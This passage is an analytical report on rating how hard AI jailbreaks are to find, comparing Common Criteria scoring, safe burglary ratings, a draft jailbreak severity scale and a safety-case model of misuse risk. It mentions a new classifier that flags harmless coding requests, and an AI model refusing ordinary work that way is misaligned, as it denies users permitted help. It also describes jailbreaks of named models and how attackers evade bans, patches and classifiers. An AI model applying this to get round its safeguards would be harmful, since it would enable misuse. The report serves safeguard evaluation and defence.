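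Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic admitted the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong that the technique couldn't be blocked but right about the effect on defenders. In a later post, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders.

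Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne for people to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and drafted a scale for rating their severity. It doesn't appear to have published results from the programme. Those results would be the best test of the pre-release claim, particularly if they included the number of participants and the hours they worked. Other evidence since the model's return is limited. FAR.AI's automated search in July found no universal jailbreak, but it used only known techniques. Pliny claimed the same month to have a technique that works on all the leading models, but this is unverified.

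In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and again changed what the safeguards allow. According to Anthropic, they are designed to block the same risky exchanges as Fable 5's but allow some vulnerability discovery, as Claude Opus 5's do. Fable 5.1 may therefore give on request some of the help that Amazon's researchers had to coax out of Fable 5 in June. Jailbreak counts for the two models can't be compared directly, because the same answer could be a jailbreak on Fable 5 and ordinary use on Fable 5.1.

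## Attacker-effort ratings in Common Criteria, safe testing and AI

When Anthropic and the US government disagreed about Fable 5 in June 2026, they had no agreed scale for how hard a jailbreak was to produce or how much it mattered. Other industries have long had scales for how difficult an attack is. Common Criteria evaluators of IT products add up points for what an attack requires, and safe testers count the minutes a crew with tools needs to get in. Both methods look attractive for AI safeguards, but their ratings would mean something different because a jailbreak differs from a burglary.

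### Five factors and their points

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of IT products such as firewalls and bank cards. The points below come from Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the shared methodology its evaluators follow. ISO (2026), the international standards body, published a new edition in May 2026.

Attack potential is a score for the effort it takes to create an attack and show that it works on the product. Evaluators give points for five factors:

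| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 as the time rises from two months to six; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
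| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing a method and carrying out the attack. A proficient person knows how the type of product under attack behaves, while an expert also knows how to devise new attacks. "Multiple experts" applies only if separate steps need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Restricted knowledge is information a developer shares under a non-disclosure agreement, while critical knowledge is known to only a few individuals.

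The window of opportunity is the access an attack needs. It is measured in time and in samples of the product, since some attacks destroy the sample. Easy access means less than a day and fewer than ten samples. Moderate access means less than a month and fewer than 100 samples, and anything beyond that is difficult. If attackers can't get enough access, evaluators treat the attack as unexploitable. Specialised equipment is anything an attacker can acquire without undue effort, including hundreds of linked PCs or extensive custom scripts.

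The factors can partly replace one another, since an expert or a better tool may save weeks. Motivation gets no points of its own. The methodology describes it as hard to convert into a probability of attack, though it affects how much expertise and money an attacker will commit.

The total determines the band, and the band determines which of five assurance levels, VAN.1 to VAN.5, the product can still meet:

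| Points | Attack potential needed | Highest level the product can meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | VAN.4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | VAN.5 |

### How evaluators use the scores

A developer chooses the level in advance, according to the attackers it expects. An evaluation at VAN.4, for example, goes roughly like this:

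1. The developer claims that the product resists attackers with Moderate attack potential.
2. The evaluators look for weaknesses in public sources, including conference papers and university theses, and then in the developer's design documents.
3. They write penetration tests in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat them, and run them.
4. They score the attacks that work. If any scores below 20, the product fails.
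5. They report harder attacks as residual vulnerabilities, which the certificate tolerates.

The successful attack that takes the least effort therefore decides the result. This is stricter than averaging the time to first jailbreak, because one lucky find changes an average only a little. Evaluators may also lower the rating if several weaknesses are hard to exploit separately but make each other easier to exploit, which could matter for layered safeguards. The basic model doesn't count reliance on luck, so an evaluator would have to decide separately how to treat a jailbreak that works only one time in ten.

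The points are conventions, and the methodology warns that they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. In its worked example, an attacker guesses a four-digit pass number at a terminal that allows 60 tries an hour. With 5,026 permitted numbers, finding the right one takes 2,513 tries on average, or about 42 hours. A layman could do this with standard equipment, so the attack scores only one point on a scale designed to separate days from months. The example describes this score as too low to rate, although the table puts everything from 0 to 9 in the Basic band.

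### Scoring a seven-hour jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Model B, which took an expert just over seven hours, shows how these tables would score a typical red-teaming result. The score below is an illustrative calculation, not an official rating, and assumes that the expert had only an ordinary customer's access. The right-hand column uses the choices most favourable to the developer. The calculation counts accounts as samples of the product, because a ban uses up an account much as a failed attack can destroy a chip.

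| Factor | Plain reading | Generous reading |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Within one day: 0 | Same hours spread over a week: 1 |
| Expertise | One jailbreaking expert: 6 | Also a biologist to check the answers: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Less than a day, fewer than ten accounts: 1 | Fewer than 100 accounts, because of bans: 4 |
| Equipment | Laptop and ordinary software: 0 | The same: 0 |
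| Total | 7 (Basic) | 13 (Enhanced-Basic) |

The safeguard would fail even the lowest level on the plain reading, but on the generous reading it would reach VAN.2 and miss VAN.3 by one point. On either reading, most of the points come from the attacker's expertise.

The improvement from Model A to Model B almost disappears on this scale, because ten minutes and seven hours both score zero for time. Someone who could apply the public attack on Model A might count as proficient, which would give a total of 4. Model B's total would then be only three points higher and in the same band, even though attacking it took about 40 times as long.

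Longer attacks score higher. One participant in Anthropic's bounty reported spending 100 hours on a universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier. At 40 hours a week, that is two and a half weeks, or 4 points for time. Adding 6 for expertise and 4 for moderate access gives 14, just inside the Moderate band. Six weeks of continual access would score 7 for time, 6 for expertise and 10 for access, a total of 23, which is High. But if the expert spent those six weeks on an open-weight model and needed only an afternoon with the real target, the total would fall to 14. Common Criteria notes that some attacks need considerable offline effort and only brief access.

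The tables account for testers' access better than hours alone do. The seven-hour attack would have scored 10 if it had depended on internal safeguard policies that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement, and 14 if it had depended on sensitive information. Several published red-teaming times come from testers with such access.

A table designed for jailbreaks could use finer steps for time. Standards bodies are already adapting attack potential for machine learning, though for a different purpose. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* describes a proposed table for deep-learning image recognition, as in face recognition or autonomous driving, which evaluators could also use in other fields. ISO was still developing the standard in June 2026. The Common Criteria Users Forum (CCUF, 2026) also refers to work on ISO/IEC 26160,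 a standard for evaluating AI functions.

Even a finer table might lose too much information by adding the points into one total. *RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risk in machine-learning systems such as self-driving cars, concludes that no single value can represent an attacker's effort, and interprets four values separately. A jailbreak that scores 7 points for expertise and access differs from one that scores 7 points for two months of unskilled work, because developers often claim protection only against novices.

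### Finding an attack and repeating it

Common Criteria assumes that finding a vulnerability produces a script that someone can use to repeat the attack on another copy of the product. The general methodology combines the effort of finding the attack with the effort of repeating it. Smartcard evaluators score the two stages separately and add the scores, under rules in the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024). The identification score measures the effort needed to demonstrate the attack for the first time, and the exploitation score measures the effort needed to repeat it, for instance once somebody has published a script online.

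The smartcard rules also use different point tables and bands, so the seven points above can't be transferred directly to the smartcard scale. According to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, an attack scoring 15 or less gives the card no rating, 16–20 gives Basic, 21–24 Enhanced-Basic, 25–30 Moderate and 31 or more High. The European Union's certification scheme has its own edition of the rules, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025).

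According to slides from CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, smartcards needed their own rating table because the state of the art was changing very quickly and powerful attacks weren't necessarily costly. Both reasons also apply to jailbreaks.

Scoring the finding and repeating of an attack separately would make the weakness exposed by a seven-hour jailbreak clearer. Under the general tables, copying the finished prompt would score 0 or 1, because it takes minutes, no expertise, public information and a laptop. Someone repeating a laboratory attack on a bank card may still need the card, the equipment and some skill. For jailbreaks, nearly all the protection comes from the difficulty of finding the attack. Adding the two scores would hide this, because an attack that is hard to find but very easy to repeat could get the same total as one that is fairly hard at both stages. It would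 be better to publish the two scores side by side.

### Minutes of tool time on a safe

Burglary standards measure resistance by how long a product withstands attack. The best-known American one is UL's *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), also called UL 687, reaffirmed in 2020. Its class names combine the type of attack with a number of minutes. TL-15 and TL-30 safes resist tools for 15 and 30 minutes, TRTL safes also resist cutting torches, and TXTL safes resist explosives as well. In most classes without the suffix X6, testers attack only the door and front face, while in X6 classes they also attack the body (UL, 2009).

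For a TL-30 rating, two testers have 30 minutes of net working time to break in, according to *A TL Rated Safe Guide* by the manufacturer American Security Safes. The retailer Safe and Vault Store explains that net working time includes only the moments when a tool is touching the safe, so a real burglary would take far longer. For both TL classes, breaking in means opening the door or cutting a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. *Burglary Rating Classification*, a page by the retailer Security Safe Store, lists the TL-15 tools as common mechanical and electrical hand tools.

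The European standard, EN 1143-1, also accounts for the tools. Its 2012 text, which Malaysia adopted as Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014), describes the test:

1. The crew studies the safe and its technical documents, including drawings of the locks, bolts and protective materials. It may try things out first.
2. It chooses the tools and the plan that it thinks will give the lowest score.
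3. No more than two people work on the safe at a time. A timekeeper, who has no other job except recording events, runs the clock while a tool touches the safe.
4. The attack succeeds when a test block fits through the hole. For partial access, one of the permitted blocks is a cylinder 125 mm across, and for complete access one is 350 mm across. Opening or removing the door also counts as complete access.

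The score is in resistance units:

*V* = *t* × *c* + *B*

Here *t* is the total tool time in minutes, *c* is the highest coefficient among the tools used, and *B* is the sum of the tools' basic values. The coefficient reflects noise, smoke and anything else that might give the burglars away. The basic value reflects how hard a tool is to obtain, transport and operate, including the knowledge required. One resistance unit is a minute's work with a tool whose coefficient is 1 and whose basic value is 0.

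Suppose a loud tool has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 15, and opens a hole for partial access in ten minutes. The attack scores 10 × 5 + 15 = 65 units. A quiet tool with a coefficient of 1 and no basic value might take an hour, for a score of 60. The quiet attack is easier overall despite taking longer, so the safe's resistance is 60 units. That meets the grade II minimum of 50 units for partial access but not the grade III minimum of 80. For complete access, grade II requires at least 80 units. Grades for safes run from 0, which requires 30 units, to X, which requires 900 for partial access and 1,350 for complete access.

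Safe ratings don't cover every way of opening a safe. EN 1143-1 prohibits picking the lock during the test and relies on a separate standard for locks. It also requires testers to disable time locks that might add to the measured resistance.

A safe-testing crew plans its attack from the drawings before the clock starts, so the rating covers only the time taken to carry out the plan. Red-teaming hours usually measure the search for a plan, which takes up most of a jailbreaker's seven hours. Under the safe rules, the institute's experts would have found their jailbreak before timing began, and the rating would have covered only the moments it takes to send the finished prompt.

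### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, after the dispute over Fable 5. It worked on the draft with partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. The scale grades a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Output that speeds up experts scores more than output that helps only novices, and unreliable output scores less because the attacker has to sort the good from the bad.
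- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little work and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0. Assessors can raise the level given by the sum but not lower it. They can raise it, for example, if there is no quick fix or if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software.

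The first two axes grade what the attacker gains, which attack potential leaves out. The last two grade effort in reverse, so an easier attack scores higher. These two resemble the two stages of the smartcard rules, with discoverability corresponding roughly to identification and ease of weaponization to exploitation. A universal cyber jailbreak that took experts seven hours would probably score in the middle for discoverability, since the lowest score is for attacks that take months of specialist work. It would score high for ease of weaponization if the finished prompt works for anyone. Once somebody posts the prompt online, discoverability rises to the maximum and the level may rise too, even though nobody has done any more work on the attack.

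A rating can also fall over time. Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, if no other tool could find the flaw then. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak provides no capability gain and scores CJS-0.

The draft's discoverability score could cause trouble because it combines how hard a technique is to find with whether anyone has kept it secret. A technique so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. A jailbreak that someone finds in ten minutes and reports straight to the developer fits both descriptions. It should probably score high, because the next person could find it in ten minutes too. Separate scores for ease of discovery and secrecy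 would avoid the problem.

Adding the axes may also put a jailbreak that offers many people a little help at the same level as one that could give a few people a great deal. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, both get 10 points when the first scores 1 for gain, 1 for breadth and 4 on each effort axis, and the second scores 4 for gain, 4 for breadth, 2 for weaponization and 0 for discoverability.

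The scale would have clarified the argument over Amazon's finding but not settled it. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain was close to zero, so the finding would probably rate CJS-0. Someone who expected the technique to work on harder flaws too would have rated it higher.

### Where the comparison with safes fails

A safe's rating measures the effort every burglar must spend, whereas the time to first jailbreak measures effort that one attacker spends once, after which others can copy the jailbreak with almost no effort. If 1,000 crews each open a TL-30 safe, they need at least 500 hours of tool time in total. If 1,000 people share a jailbreak that took seven hours to find, the search averages about 25 seconds per person.

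AI developers, unlike safe makers, can protect every user's copy of a system at once with a single patch. A jailbreak's value to attackers therefore depends on how long it keeps working as well as how long it took to find, and a rating in hours measures only the time to find it. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find and is patched a day later may be worth less to attackers than one that takes 70 hours to find and stays unpatched for a month.

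Delaying a burglar is useful to a safe's owner partly because someone may arrive during the attack. EN 1143-1 requires safes of grade III and above to have a hole for an alarm cable, or to be ready for one. Account monitoring could similarly interrupt an attack on an AI model. But a jailbreaker can stop after an hour, come back next week under another name, or do most of the work on an open-weight model that nobody monitors, so a safeguard that takes seven hours to break doesn't give the developer seven hours to respond.

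Burglars' tools also change slowly. A safe's tool test from 2012 is probably still informative, although new methods do appear. The 2012 edition of EN 1143-1, for example, added a gas-explosion test for cash machines. Jailbreakers' tools now include AI models that improve within months, so the same safeguard could take a specialist far fewer hours to break next year. Smartcards are a closer comparison here, because their evaluators have had to revise the rules as attacks improved.

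Finally, a safe sold in a shop has the same design as the one tested in the laboratory, but an AI safeguard may change within days of a test, as Fable 5's did. A change to the classifier can make some jailbreaks harder and others easier, so a rating is almost useless if the safeguard changes often.

### What AI testing could borrow

Despite these differences, AI testers can adopt the parts of the older systems that make results comparable. The simplest is a fixed team. A red-teaming standard could specify two experts with a record of finding universal jailbreaks, working 80 hours each, and a dedicated timekeeper. Independent timekeeping would have spared Anthropic much of the trouble of reconstructing hours from query logs. iTeh Standards' *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) describes a similar European method that sets evaluators' skill levels and estimates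 the work each task needs.

The standard could also publish a dated list of permitted tools, meaning the AI models, software and collections of known jailbreaks that a crew may use. FAR.AI's minimal standard, which covers known jailbreaks and easily found combinations, is already close to an attack with a fixed tool list. The standard could usefully borrow the coefficients for noisy tools too. A technique that sets off a classifier 50 times before it works is riskier for an attacker than one that never sets it off, so testers could add a time penalty for each flag. This would extend Clymer and colleagues' proposed penalty for bans to the warnings that come before them.

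The testing crew's skill affects the result even for safes, so EN 1143-1 recommends that laboratories be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, and take part in audits and joint tests. AI testing laboratories could run a joint test once or twice a year by all attacking the same unchanged open-weight model. If one took five hours to break its safeguards and another took 50, readers would know how cautiously to treat a single laboratory's figures. Accreditation would show that a laboratory follows its procedures and keeps proper records, but it wouldn't guarantee that its staff would think of the next new attack technique.

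Ratings for AI safeguards should also expire. Under the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022), evaluators repeat their search of public vulnerability databases if the last one was 30 days or more before the final version of the report. A developer could set a similar time limit for a jailbreak rating, and end the rating earlier if it changes a safeguard or a relevant technique becomes public. Renewing the rating would require a new search by the red team, not just a replay of known jailbreaks.

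## From red-team hours to estimates of misuse risk

A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to break could prevent most misuse or almost none, depending on how much work attackers would otherwise face and how easily they give up. A developer can connect red-teaming hours to misuse risk in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues published an example in May 2025 to show how a developer could use those hours in deciding whether to release a system.

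### The institute's guidance

The example builds on guidance that the institute had published three months earlier. The AI Security Institute's principles ask developers to take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent.
2. List the safeguards the deployed system will have.
3. Gather evidence that they work.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough, and write down why.

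These steps do not specify how much effort is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the example safety case as one way to set a threshold. The developer measures how much time the safeguards add to an attack, estimates how much harm that delay prevents, and compares the remaining harm with a limit it set in advance, such as a number of expected deaths per year.

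The hypothetical developer knows that, without safeguards, its model could help with a harmful project, so it can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. The developer considers only novices, and counts an attempt only if somebody works on it for more than two weeks.

### Timing the red team

The main test goes like this:

1. Experts on the threat write harmful requests covering each stage of the project. They keep the list from the people who build the safeguards.
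2. Red-teamers try to get answers, in any order and any wording. They may use the internet, other AI models and a cash budget.
3. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Red-teamers see their scores and can resubmit, though only every few minutes.
4. The developer plots the requests each red-teamer has fulfilled against the hours they have spent.

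An attacker who needs many answers cares about how the total time grows with the number of answers, as well as the time to first jailbreak. Suppose finding a universal jailbreak for one safeguard takes 40 hours, while another safeguard requires a new jailbreak for every request, each taking two hours. The second looks 20 times weaker by time to first jailbreak, but an attacker who needs 60 answers would spend 120 hours on it and only 40 on the first.

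Hired red-teamers get a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the measured risk, while bounty participants earn money only for requests they get the model to fulfill. Nobody on the red team may own shares in the developer, because a shareholder might be less motivated to find jailbreaks that could delay a launch. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated.

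### Adding the cost of bans and patches

Bans would leave red-teamers less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer turns bans off in the main test and adds a time penalty for each ban they would have received. The penalty is based on a "ban evaluation", in which another team tries to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a red-teamer finds a jailbreak in 20 hours and would have been banned once, and a new account takes ten hours to get, her total is 30 hours.

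Simple addition could be wrong in either direction. An attacker who opens several accounts in advance would lose less time to bans. One who fears a police report might quit after the first ban, and a count of hours can't capture that effect.

Patching needs a different adjustment. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could get answers to everything on the list before the next daily patch, but experts in the example think a real novice could use no more than three answers a day, because the rest of the project takes time. During the test, the developer therefore patches after 24 hours or three answers, whichever comes first.

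If red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the test will contain too few patches to show how well patching works. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak and giving each variation to a different red-teamer. This provides more data on patching, though all the variations of a given jailbreak come from one idea.

### From delay to harm

The developer then puts the hours into an uplift model, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts per year, how long attackers will keep working, the damage from a success, and the chance of success after a given time without AI. Tests of the model without safeguards show how much it would raise that chance. The expected harm per year is

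*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts, *D* is the damage per success, *f*(*t*) is the distribution of time attackers will invest, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success across attackers.

Safeguards change *p*(*t*) by delaying progress:

*p*_safeguarded(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_unguarded(*r*/*Q*)

An attacker who makes *Q* requests per day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests, and the safeguards add *E*(*r*), the time spent getting past them. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, only later. The uplift is the expected harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the expected harm with no assistant. (The paper's printed formula for the harm with no assistant uses the curve for the unguarded one, apparently by mistake.)

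Subtracting the harm that would happen without AI improves on ordinary red-teaming. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises red-team exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and red-team reports for rarely comparing AI with ordinary tools such as web search. A controlled trial can provide that comparison. In a trial described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25%, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63%, though all of the second group's plans had critical failures. The trial scored only plans, so experts would still have to judge how much time such help saves on a real project.

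### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for easy arithmetic, and the model is simpler than Clymer and colleagues' because it assumes the project takes a fixed number of hours.

- Ten people a year make a serious attempt, and 10% of those who finish the project succeed.
- Half of the people still working give up with every further 200 hours. This is a constant hazard rate applied to quitting.
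- The project takes 1,200 hours without AI and 400 with an unguarded assistant.
- The attacker needs 60 answers, and the developer patches each jailbreak after three, so the attacker needs 20 jailbreaks.
- Red-teamers take 20 hours to find each jailbreak, and the ban evaluation adds ten.

The calculation then takes four steps:

1. Getting past the safeguards takes 20 × 30 = 600 hours, so the whole project takes 1,000 hours.
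2. The share of people who keep going for 1,000 hours is one half multiplied by itself five times, or 1/32.
3. The expected number of successes is 10 × 1/32 × 10% = 0.031 a year, or one every 32 years.
4. Without AI, the project takes 1,200 hours, 1/64 of people finish, and there are 0.016 successes a year. The assistant therefore adds about 0.016.

Suppose the developer's limit is 0.02 additional successes a year. The safeguarded assistant is within it, while an unguarded one would add 0.234, more than ten times the limit. Multiplying the number of additional successes by the damage per success would give the expected harm.

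The table changes one assumption at a time:

| Changed assumption | Hours to finish | Successes per year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| A public jailbreak works all year, with no patches or bans | 400 | 0.250 | 0.234 |
| Attackers need 40 hours per jailbreak | 1,200 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Attackers need 10 hours per jailbreak | 800 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
| Patching fails, and one jailbreak gets all 60 answers | 430 | 0.225 | 0.210 |
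| Half of attackers give up every 400 hours | 1,000 | 0.177 | 0.052 |
| Half of attackers give up every 100 hours | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |

Attackers who need 40 hours per jailbreak would take 1,400 hours with the assistant, so they are better off without it and it adds nothing to the risk of misuse.

If red-teamers hold back, the developer underestimates risk, just as it would if real attackers were more skilled than the red-teamers. Suppose they could have found each jailbreak in 10 hours but took 20. The true added risk is 0.047, but the developer calculates 0.016 and releases the model. Bonuses make holding back less likely, but a contractor who expects to be hired again might save a good technique for the next round. Dropping the worst performers doesn't help if everyone holds back.

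In this example, most of the protection comes from patching. Without it, the attacker needs one jailbreak instead of 20, and finding that one would have to take 590 hours to cause the same delay. The longest time any participant reported for a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's four classifier campaigns was 100 hours. So a developer that patches slowly can't rely on a time to first jailbreak of a few hours, or even a few days, to deter someone whose project takes several months.

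The model could treat effort in dollars similarly. *AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower limit of $14,200 on the cost of a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The novice in the safety case has up to $30,000, so this limit doesn't rule out that they could afford one.

### A month to respond

A single published jailbreak can remove the delay that safeguards impose on attackers, because copying it takes almost no effort. Clymer and colleagues respond that the resulting harm would take time to occur. The developer they describe releases the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit, keeps red-teaming it after release, and either fixes any dangerous weakness within a month or restricts access. The red team may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on the dark web, as attackers would.

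They call the choice of one month arbitrary and tested it with a simulation. In it, attackers start at random times, and at some point a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. With the paper's example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. In the worked example above, a novice who started on the day the jailbreak appeared would need ten weeks of full-time work, so a fix within a month would stop them. People already well into their projects might finish before the fix.

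This reply works only for misuse projects that take a long time. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a developer probably couldn't respond in time if a few requests were enough to cause serious harm, and they leave that problem for future work. Their approach therefore suits biological weapons much better than cyberattacks that take days. The simulation also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts. A widely reported jailbreak could easily attract people who otherwise wouldn't have tried, and doubling the number of attempts would double the expected harm.

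### Can anyone forecast how long attackers persist?

The risk estimate depends heavily on forecasts of how long attackers will persist, and nobody has checked those forecasts against a representative group of real attackers. In the table, changing how quickly attackers are assumed to give up raises the added risk about 70-fold, from 0.0007 to 0.052, with the same safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues describe their uplift model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but they think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Their main way of handling the uncertainty is to choose cautious inputs, though they warn that too much caution would be "crying wolf" and would burden companies unnecessarily.

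The most cautious value for an input isn't always obvious. More persistent attackers finish more projects with the assistant, but they also finish more without it. If nobody ever gave up, the assistant in the worked example would add no risk, because everyone would finish without it. The added risk is highest when half of the remaining attackers give up about every 750 hours, and a developer could find that value only by trying many.

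*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the baseline annual risk of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained certain capabilities. *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same study, reports that experts' estimates fell almost to the baseline when they considered measures such as safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. These forecasts support the idea that safeguards help, but they don't show how much each additional hour of delay reduces the risk.

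Experts may not be the best people to make these estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial of AI help in a laboratory. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. The participants also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold gain from AI, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double. A developer could reasonably ask both groups to estimate the inputs to a misuse estimate and publish each group's results.

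### Rare attackers and paid testers

Paid red-teamers differ from the few people who would attempt large-scale harm. Clymer and colleagues try to ensure that these differences raise the risk estimate. They hire people with jailbreaking credentials and give them at least as much information and money as a novice attacker would have. They also let red-teamers start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker would have to ask for whatever the project needed next.

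But the paper claims only that red-teamers are more competent than attackers *on average*, and an average can hide the fastest attackers, who add the most risk. Suppose half the attackers in the worked example need ten hours per jailbreak and half need 30. The average is still 20, but the assistant now adds 0.023 successes a year, which is over the limit, because the fast half are four times as likely to finish. For this reason, the paper uses a full distribution of evasion times, though it comes from red-teamers rather than attackers.

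Credentials may also be the wrong basis for matching red-teamers to attackers. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that "orchestration" now separates high-risk from low-risk actors, while technical skill no longer does. A mediocre jailbreaker who is good at organising AI tools could therefore be more dangerous than one would infer from the red team's results. The study covers only cyber misuse by people Anthropic caught.

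Records of real misuse could eventually replace some of the guesses. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some involving biological misuse. Logs from such cases could show how long people keep trying after a refusal. However, each ban produces a censored observation, because the log ends before the person gives up.

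### How Anthropic argues its own case

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 reaches a conclusion about misuse without an hours-based model. Its argument concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and rests on how often a good jailbreak is available:

1. Making such a weapon takes a non-expert months, with dozens of questions along the way.
2. The attacker therefore needs a universal jailbreak that keeps working and doesn't make the model's answers much worse.
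3. Such jailbreaks are rarely public, and Anthropic patches the ones it learns about.

An earlier analysis predicted that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. As of February, Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. It judged its models' contribution to catastrophic risk in this category to be "very low but not negligible".

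The availability of working jailbreaks is easier to monitor than attackers' persistence, but a developer can't convert it directly into delay. An attacker who needs 60 answers and gets three a day needs 20 days with a working jailbreak. If one works on a tenth of days, that takes about 200 days, but waiting takes far less effort than 200 days of work. The attacker might also ask all 60 questions on the first day a jailbreak works. Anthropic says it isn't sure whether a single session that produces a detailed plan would be enough.

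Red-teaming is supporting evidence in the argument. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and reports an average of more than 100 active participants a month. It infers from the limited number of jailbreaks they find that an attacker would struggle to find one alone. It doesn't publish the participants' hours, so outsiders can't use them in an uplift model. It also says that fixing the privately reported jailbreaks took longer than it had hoped, which matters a great deal if patching provides most of the delay.

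### A gap that red-teaming couldn't reveal

The safety case also includes the claim that safeguards will stay in place after release. Anthropic disclosed a serious exception in its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors use the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about.

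Anthropic therefore gave its February rating without knowing that this gap was open. No number of hours spent attacking the classifiers would have revealed it, because the contractors didn't have to get past the classifiers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security professionals, notes that the company later raised its rating for this category, though not above "low".

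Two 2026 proposals would make such gaps easier to notice. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major way they offer a model, instead of once per model. It notes that current evaluations mostly ignore access controls and monitoring after release, and it sketches combined "safeguard levels" for judging the whole system against different attackers. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that safety cases for AI alignment neglect managing hazards throughout a system's life, which is a central purpose of safety cases in other industries. Clymer and colleagues' misuse case handles this better because the red-teaming continues after release, but a red team that attacks only the public product would still have missed the contractors' platform.

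An outside reviewer might ask about such platforms. The UK guidance recommends that developers share their justification with third parties for criticism. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not.
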